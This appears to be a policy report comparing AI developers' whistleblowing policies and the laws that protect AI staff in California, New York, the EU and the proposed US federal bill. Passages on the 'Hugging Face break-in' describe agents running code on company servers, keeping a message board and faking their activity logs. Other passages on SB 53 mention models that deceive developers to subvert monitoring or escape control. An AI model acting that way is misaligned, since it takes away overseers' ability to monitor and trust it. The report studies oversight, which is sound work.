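The biggest gap is that reports don't go to a neutral party. OpenAI receives the report, employs the person who made it, decides whether the case becomes public, and faces the embarrassment if it does. Appeals to senior leadership stay inside the company. The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which suggests that a neutral body doesn't need independent funding but does need to keep reporters' names from anyone who could punish them. An outside nonprofit or a government institute could fill this role for AI developers.

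Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI development than in aviation. Thousands of crews land at a busy airport, so a report about its taxiways doesn't necessarily identify the crew that filed it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and perhaps a dozen people know about a particular training run. Even with the name removed, a report detailed enough to be useful might reveal who wrote it to any colleague who read it. That person has to rely on the company's promises about how it treats people who raise concerns.

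## What do AI developers' policies for raising concerns let an employee do?

A company's raising-concerns policy sets out what staff may report, to whom, and how the company promises to treat them afterwards. OpenAI has published its full policy, and Anthropic has published part of its own. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep theirs private, so outsiders know them only through summaries and the companies' answers to surveys.

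### Two tracks at OpenAI

The current version of OpenAI's policy, dated January 12, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or bypassing security controls, is behaviour that breaks a law or a company policy or endangers people in the workplace. A breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

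OpenAI staff can report misconduct to their manager, HR, Legal, the compliance team, security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The company prefers that staff raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of research and product launches, because judging these concerns takes a lot of context. Anyone who is unsure how to do that, is uncomfortable doing it or thinks an issue needs more attention can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line.

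OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and reports to the appropriate manager. The person who reported the misconduct should normally get an update within 30 days. After cases of harassment, discrimination or retaliation, OpenAI may also check 30 to 45 days later whether that person has suffered for speaking up.

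OpenAI handles a safety concern through a lighter process, which it says is not "a formal investigation". Compliance discusses the concern with subject experts. They may decide that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leaders, to an internal safety advisory group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance promises to tell anonymous reporters when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

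OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises either kind of concern in good faith. The ban covers subtle acts, such as deliberately isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". Without such an exception, employees who reported a concern would be shielded from all criticism, but a manager who wanted to punish someone quietly would probably call the punishment performance management. OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify a user of the Integrity Line, and it can send that person questions through the line.

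OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors employed by another firm should normally report misconduct to that firm first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. It may not cover outside evaluators who test a model without payment, because it is unclear whether they are "providing services".

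Anyone the policy covers may also report concerns to a government agency without telling OpenAI. But OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and only the EU appendix describes when the law may protect a public disclosure. In a post announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

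### A test that nobody monitors

Suppose an OpenAI employee discovers that a test of a model's hacking ability is running without a monitor. The evaluation team switched off safeguards that would have distorted the results. The infrastructure team moved the test to a cheaper group of machines, which the monitoring system did not cover. The monitoring team decided to cover the company's coding agents first, because far more people used them. Nobody decided to leave the test unmonitored, so the employee can't name a wrongdoer.

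The policy helps here because the employee doesn't have to accuse anyone. OpenAI lists weaknesses in monitoring among its examples of safety concerns, and it protects employees from retaliation as long as they reasonably believe the concern needs more attention. Since August, OpenAI has required monitors on tests in which its most capable models use tools, so the test might now break a rule. But the breach would be unintentional, so the case would still take the lighter track.

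The employee may have trouble deciding whether to speak up. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated and, if it was, not to assume that something has gone wrong. Each of the three teams' choices could pass that test, so an employee who judged them one at a time might drop the matter. However, OpenAI also encourages staff to speak up when a process worries them.

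Ordinary discussion may not resolve the concern either, because each team can truthfully say that its own part was reasonable. In one passage, OpenAI asks for safety concerns that discussion has failed to address, which could sound as if employees must try discussion first. But another passage allows escalation "at any time", so the employee doesn't have to argue with all three teams first.

Compliance then tries to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information. That question suits this case because nobody made the decision, and a careful reviewer would find someone who has to make it. But Compliance may also conclude that a decision "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement", and a hurried reviewer could conclude that about each of the three choices.

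The test continues during the review because the policy does not provide for a pause. OpenAI's newer rule on pausing takes effect when a monitor raises an alert, and this test has no monitor. In the Hugging Face case, agents were running code on the company's servers two weeks after responders found the agents' message board, so even the 30-day update that OpenAI promises for misconduct would have come too late.

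The policy offers no appeal if the employee disagrees with the result. It also doesn't require Compliance to put anyone in charge of a problem that no team is responsible for. One added sentence could fix this second gap by requiring Compliance, when no one owns a decision, to name an owner and a date by which that person will decide.

### What the other developers offer

Anthropic has a public policy on breaches of its safety framework and a private one on violations of law and other company rules. When the public policy first appeared, it seemed to cover research partners and outside evaluators as well as staff, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. AIWI wanted to clarify how far that coverage went. Anthropic updated the policy in February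 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, staff may report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The officer also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, so without this choice staff might have to report a problem with an approval to the person who gave it. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

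Anthropic promises to investigate employees' reports of possible breaches promptly, keep a record of them and update the board on all of them every quarter, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly notify the board of a substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses (which forbid people to criticise the company) to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

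These are firmer commitments than OpenAI makes for safety concerns, but they apply to breaches of the framework, and an unmonitored test might not be a breach. The informal inquiry would help the employee find out, and if it isn't a breach, the private policy may cover it.

Less is public about the other three companies' policies. Google's public code of conduct lists reporting channels and bans retaliation, but the fuller policies are internal. In late 2025 Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. It also said staff can escalate a report, including to regulators, if the company misses its deadlines. If the private text matches these answers, Google DeepMind's policy would be better than OpenAI's on these points for an employee reporting the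 unmonitored test.

Meta keeps its whistleblower policy private but summarises it in its code of conduct. It is also writing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3. Staff will be able to report anonymously. All reports will end up with an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a complaint about a decision by the Chief AI Officer would reach that officer.

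xAI gave a brief reason for not publishing its policy in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025): "Only applies to xAI employees". That is an odd reason, because prospective employees might want to read it too. In the later survey, xAI listed violations of law as the only concerns its policy explicitly covers. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the person's identity, and it named no particular forms of retaliation that the policy prohibits. On those answers, the unmonitored test would fall outside the policy unless it broke a law.

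| Company | Full policy public? | What staff may report | Promised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days. Safety: no deadline |
| Anthropic | Only the part on its safety framework | Breaches of the framework. A private policy covers law and other company rules | No deadline published |
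| Google DeepMind | No | Breaches of law or its safety framework, other safety concerns, misleading statements about AI | Acknowledgement in 7 days, outcome within 90 days |
| Meta | No | The same categories as Google DeepMind | No deadline published |
| xAI | No | Breaches of law | No deadline |

The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on the companies' own survey answers.

### What the ratings measure

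The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether the policy offers an appeal or protects the people who investigate reports. The items come largely from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. In July 2026, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

The gaps between the top three scores are too small to mean much. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for letting investigators communicate with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy describes this. The institute weights its five groups of items equally, so changing this score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. Google also got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google DeepMind had told the institute that it does this.

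The scores also rest on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have published texts that anyone can check, while Google's score comes from its survey answers, Meta's comes mostly from its survey answers, and xAI's comes from answers it gave in the previous round. Companies may describe themselves generously. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or board committee, but its policy lists neither as a recipient of reports. It also said it protects disclosures to outsiders under all the conditions in the question, which included journalists among the possible recipients, but its attached note mentioned only government agencies. Readers can find these discrepancies because OpenAI published its policy, but they can't run the same check on companies that haven't published theirs.

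A rating of safety frameworks produced a very different order. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was "speak-up culture", meaning what the framework promises to people who report problems:

- Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%.
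- Microsoft and xAI scored 75%.
- OpenAI scored 25%, and most of the others scored 10% or less.

xAI did well because its framework promises protection to staff who report noncompliance, including to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI did badly because its framework mentions a policy for raising concerns without promising that there will be no retaliation. That promise is in the policy itself, which the researchers did not count, since they read only the frameworks. Their method treats companies alike but penalises a company for putting a promise in a separate document. An employee at OpenAI has the promise either way.

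Stelling and colleagues disclose that they work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework. They scored an older version of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. Despite its name, the criterion measures what companies wrote, not whether anyone feels able to speak up. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more than it writes down or fail to do what it promised.

AIWI has examined OpenAI's policy most closely. It compared the original three-page version from 2024 with the EU directive and the principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Legal scholars and practitioners helped with the review, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and OpenAI later published a 13-page revision. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI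 judged that the revision significantly or partly addressed eight of the recommendations, including three of the five most critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance in OpenAI's updated policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives. It also found no appeals process, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no mention of the monthly updates that California's law on frontier AI requires. AIWI's review is preliminary and covers only the written policy, so OpenAI may have some of these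 measures in practice.

### What AI staff know and trust

Even a good policy does little for employees who do not know about it. *AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal to developers to publish their policies, reports on interviews with current and former employees and contractors at leading developers, many of whom did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage anyone quietly considering a report.

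AIWI also ran an anonymous survey, in which one respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures and another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's policy names this kind of retaliation, but employees would find it hard to prove.

The appeal doesn't state how many people AIWI interviewed or surveyed, or what share gave each answer. People who talk to a whistleblower organisation probably worry more about retaliation than their colleagues do. The findings show that some staff distrust these channels, but not how many. A company could find out by surveying all its staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

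### Do internal channels work?

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from ordinary companies. In a 2020 study, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article on an earlier stage of the research, they reported that an increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

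This correlation doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. They may have, by letting managers learn of problems early and fix them. But companies with good managers may also get more reports, because staff trust the managers, and fewer lawsuits, because the managers treat people well. In that case, a poorly run company would gain little by advertising its hotline. A stronger test would introduce a hotline at randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest.

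The study is still evidence against the belief that many reports are a bad sign. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits. If misconduct were the main reason some companies had more reports, those companies should have had more lawsuits too.

AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a firm that sells reporting systems. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss. That figure depends on companies knowing how much they lost, which they can't if some misconduct was never discovered.

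Neither result applies directly to an unmonitored AI test. Hotlines mostly receive complaints about how people behave, which an investigator can often settle by interviewing witnesses. Fixing a fault spread across three teams requires someone who understands the systems and can get the teams to change them. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

Employees who report concerns internally may face retaliation. About three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for reporting violations had first raised the matter inside their company, according to the agency's 2021 report. Yet people who had first reported internally accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases it documented, as AIWI notes. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers start internally, those who do so face retaliation at about six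 times the rate of people who go straight to the agency ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3).

That estimate is rough, because people who win awards may not be typical. Part of the difference probably comes from anonymity, because a company can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has contacted the SEC. A hotline that hides the reporter's identity would reduce the risk of punishment, unless the details of the report reveal it.

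### Publishing the results

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their policies for raising concerns, and more than 35 organisations and individuals signed its appeal. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its restrictive exit agreements. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. Transformer reported that one AI company, which AIWI would not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

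Publishing a policy for raising concerns lets outsiders point out gaps, as AIWI did with OpenAI, and lets staff read the rules without asking anyone at work for a copy. A list of reporting channels and deadlines contains no trade secrets.

AIWI's second demand is that companies publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many are anonymous, what changed as a result, how many people complained of retaliation and how many left after reporting. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI found no major AI developer that did so regularly, although Anthropic had informally shared some information about use of its reporting system during a review with METR. Anthropic's public policy commits it to monitoring how well the policy works, but not to publishing the results.

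Publishing only the number of reports could lead managers who fear a scandal over a high number to discourage reporting. A company with few reports might also reveal who made them if it described each one. To avoid this, it could combine several years or group the topics broadly. It could also publish the count alongside a staff survey on whether people know about the reporting channel and trust it.

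Compliance teams often record whether they "substantiated" a report, meaning that they confirmed a violation. The employee with the unmonitored test could be right about the danger and still have the report marked "unsubstantiated", because no one broke a rule. For such cases, companies should instead measure success by how many reports led them to change something, and how long that took.

Publishing a policy puts pressure on a company to keep its promises but doesn't give employees a way to enforce them. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that standard at-will contract terms may override a policy's promises, and advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. If a company breaks its promise not to retaliate, the employee may have to rely on whatever legal protections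 exist.

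## When does the law protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law?

In most of the United States, an employee who reports a crime at work has better legal protection than one who reports a danger that breaks no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Federal protection for private employees usually applies to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking.

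Many AI hazards are lawful, especially those that arise from several teams' reasonable choices. For example, no general law forbids a company from giving hundreds of test runs the same login. California and the European Union have brought more of these hazards under the law, mainly by turning some safety promises into legal duties. Breaking such a promise is then a violation that someone can report.

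### The dispute of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him for life from criticising the company. He risked losing equity he had already earned, worth nearly $2 million and about 85% of his family's net worth. Former staff who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed, so outsiders knew little about it until he spoke, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

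After the news site Vox published an investigation in May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from existing clauses, except where the clause bound both sides. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known the agreements let the company take back equity. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions.

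On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

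Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. These changes were voluntary, and at the time any developer could still have offered its staff an agreement like OpenAI's.

### Who can use California's SB 53, and for what danger?

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, including a whistleblower section that sets conditions on who may report, what they must believe and whom they may tell.

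The section protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but an engineer who keeps the servers running might not, even if she is the first to see a hazard on them. The definition does not include contractors or outside evaluators.

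A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the developer has violated SB 53's safety rules, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The employee does not have to show that anyone broke a law in the second case, but the danger has to be enormous. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

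- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Because the test depends on the size of a single incident, it can exclude the more harmful of two practices. Suppose one practice has a 90% chance of leading to a $40 million cyberattack, and another has a 1% chance of leading to a $2 billion attack. The expected losses are $36 million and $20 million. Only the second can meet the test, and only if a court considers a 1% chance "material", which the statute does not quantify. A practice that leads to a hundred separate $20 million attacks would not meet it either.

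The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them. They can also report to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but only if that colleague is also a covered employee. The section may therefore not protect a safety researcher who warns the head of another team's infrastructure, if that person can fix the fault but has no responsibility for safety incidents. The section does not protect disclosures to journalists.

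Within those limits the protection is strong. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to their punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. When deciding whether to order temporary relief before the case ends, a court must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

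Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. A good-faith belief is enough to use this channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. Monthly updates would help with the sense of futility that keeps many employees quiet, but SB 53 does not require the company to fix anything or pause the activity while it investigates.

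Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in its analysis that one set of amendments had gone into print only the week before, so some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill. The final definition of a covered employee supports the complaint about eligibility, but "illusion" is too strong because an older California law protects many of the people SB 53 leaves out.

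### Labor Code section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job at any company in the state if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They may report it to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or any employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection for employees who are not "covered".

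The older law protects AI staff in more cases than it did before 2026, because SB 53 created new duties that companies can violate. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, lists false statements and breaches of a published safety policy among the violations that any employee in California can report.

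An employee's protection can therefore depend on how precisely the company wrote its framework. If the company promised to run every hacking test on an isolated network, an engineer who finds a test with internet access can point to a breach. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", she would have to argue that the safeguards on that test were not appropriate. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, although these may look worse to regulators and customers.

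Even for people SB 53 covers, Section 1102.5 has the advantage of applying whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends stating this explicitly, because an employer might otherwise argue that a safety researcher who raised an alarm was just doing their job. SB 53's own section has no such wording, although raising alarms is the job of the people it covers.

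### When companies must report incidents

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A company that misses either deadline has broken the law, and section 1102.5 protects any of its California employees who report the violation.

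The Hugging Face break-in showed how little the definition covers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the early facts with the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires a model to use deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this last element would be the hardest to satisfy. They objected that a company may have to investigate before it knows whether it must report, even though reporting is meant to prompt an investigation.

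State officials reached a firmer conclusion, with a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services testifying on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether the risk was catastrophic. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

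If an OpenAI employee had told the state that the company was required to report the break-in, the employee would have been wrong about the law, on the officials' reading. Section 1102.5 could still have protected the employee, because it requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. But the employee would have had to report without knowing whether a court would find that belief reasonable.

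New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's SB 53, but the RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 inspired the other two laws, so a change to California's definition could influence laws elsewhere.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines according to the type of harm:

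| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
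| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies that sign the EU code must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must include the root cause and the chain of events. This is closer to a postmortem than California's form, which requires the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

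### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. According to guidance by Koivula and Koch, it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2, 2026. The directive protects anyone who learned of the breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as long as EU law governs the working relationship, which would exclude a Californian employee with a Californian contract.

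The directive still requires a suspected breach, but breaches of the AI Act are easier to find than breaches of SB 53. Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports weak security around such a model. That employee would not have to predict 50 casualties. However, Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

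People can report inside the company, to a public authority, or to both at once. They can go public if nobody takes adequate action within the time limit, generally three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. They may reveal trade secrets only when that is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. Member states have put these rules into national law differently, and the European Commission has found faults in several versions, so an employee needs local advice before relying on them.

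The European Commission's AI Office runs an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

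The EU delayed several of the AI Act's obligations through an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products start on August 2, 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Commission still began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

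The guidance giving August 2 as the start of whistleblower protection predates the amendment, so anyone relying on that date should confirm it. The delay also means that companies can't yet breach the postponed duties, so someone who reports a missing safeguard in a high-risk system may have to find a different law that the company has broken.

The EU code goes further than the directive in one respect, because it covers people who report a risk without alleging a breach. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, but Meta has declined to sign the code.

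### New York and the federal bill

New York employees already have a broader right than most Californians, and it does not depend on the RAISE Act. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. Before going to a public body, they generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

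The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a similar right for AI workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A House discussion draft from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on AI whistleblowers. All three were still proposals in late August. The original bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

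The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, along with double back pay and damages. A company could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

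The bill's supporters want several changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Under that wording, a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues would protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for government employees has done for decades.

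Those words cause a further problem when no one person is at fault. The first employee to recognize a danger that several teams created by accident can't easily claim that the company failed to respond, because nobody there knew about it. A court might decide that leaving a danger in place counts as a failure, or that the employee reasonably believed it did. But the bill would still protect the first warning less clearly than the second, even though the first is more useful.

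Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover reports of state AI law violations and to protect people who test models without being on the developer's payroll. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, so the bill would probably not have protected their investigators from retaliation by OpenAI. Congress has had to fix a definition like this before. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at public companies, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

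Two other requests respond to the 2024 dispute. One would name loss of equity as a form of retaliation, since courts may disagree about what unvested shares in a private company are worth. The other would ban agreements that discourage reporting, rather than only make them unenforceable after someone has reported. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has such a rule for people who report to it, and one case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues cite a government report that found broad confidentiality agreements keep people quiet even when a court would not enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

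### A hypothetical case: the long-lived passwords

Suppose an infrastructure engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco notices that passwords for a computing cluster now last 30 days instead of one hour. Her team made the change so that long training runs would stop failing overnight. The change looks only a little careless.

Two other teams have made choices that she doesn't know about. The evaluation team runs hacking tests on the same cluster, with the model's usual safeguards off. The partnerships team has opened a connection from the cluster to three small medical clinics that are trying out the company's software. Together, these choices could allow a model under test to find a password, reach the clinics and disrupt their patient records, which might seriously harm a few patients.

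While she knows only about the passwords, none of these laws clearly protects her, because she has no reason to believe that anyone has broken a law or that the public is in danger. She probably doesn't need much protection for a remark about passwords, but the remark could lead a colleague to discover the rest. At this stage she depends on her company's policy for raising concerns and on how her manager reacts.

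Now suppose she learns about the tests and the clinics over lunch, and warns both her manager and a government agency. Her position would depend on where she works:

| Law | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Probably not. Her job is not to manage safety incidents, and harm to a few patients is far below the threshold |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company has broken its published framework or another law |
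| New York Labor Law 740, if she worked there | Probably, because she reasonably believes there is a specific danger to patients |
| EU directive, if she had an EU contract | Probably, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act. Less certain if the risk comes only from internal use |
| Federal bill, if Congress passed it | Possibly, but the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond |

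SB 53 would not protect her because she is not a covered employee and the danger is too small. Moving to the safety team would make her a covered employee, and a connection to a large hospital network might put more than 50 people at risk, but she would need both changes to qualify. Section 1102.5 could protect her regardless of her job or the number of people at risk, but only if she could identify a rule that the company had broken. Otherwise, she could be unsure whether she was allowed to report the danger, even if she was certain that patients were at risk.

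She also needed to know what other teams were doing for her belief to be reasonable, and she found out by luck. Searching their files might have broken access rules and given the company a separate reason to discipline her. Koivula and Koch describe two services that could help someone who knows only part of what is happening. AIWI's Third Opinion lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit, stores insiders' encrypted accounts of their concerns, and insiders can choose to be contacted only if other people raise similar ones. If an employee on each of the three teams left an account there, someone might connect them before anyone had to make a formal accusation.

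### Is there a good case for narrow coverage?

Supporters of narrow laws usually cite cost, trade secrets and unfounded reports. A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the state's threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. An agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one, and a company busy filling in forms has less time to contain an attack.

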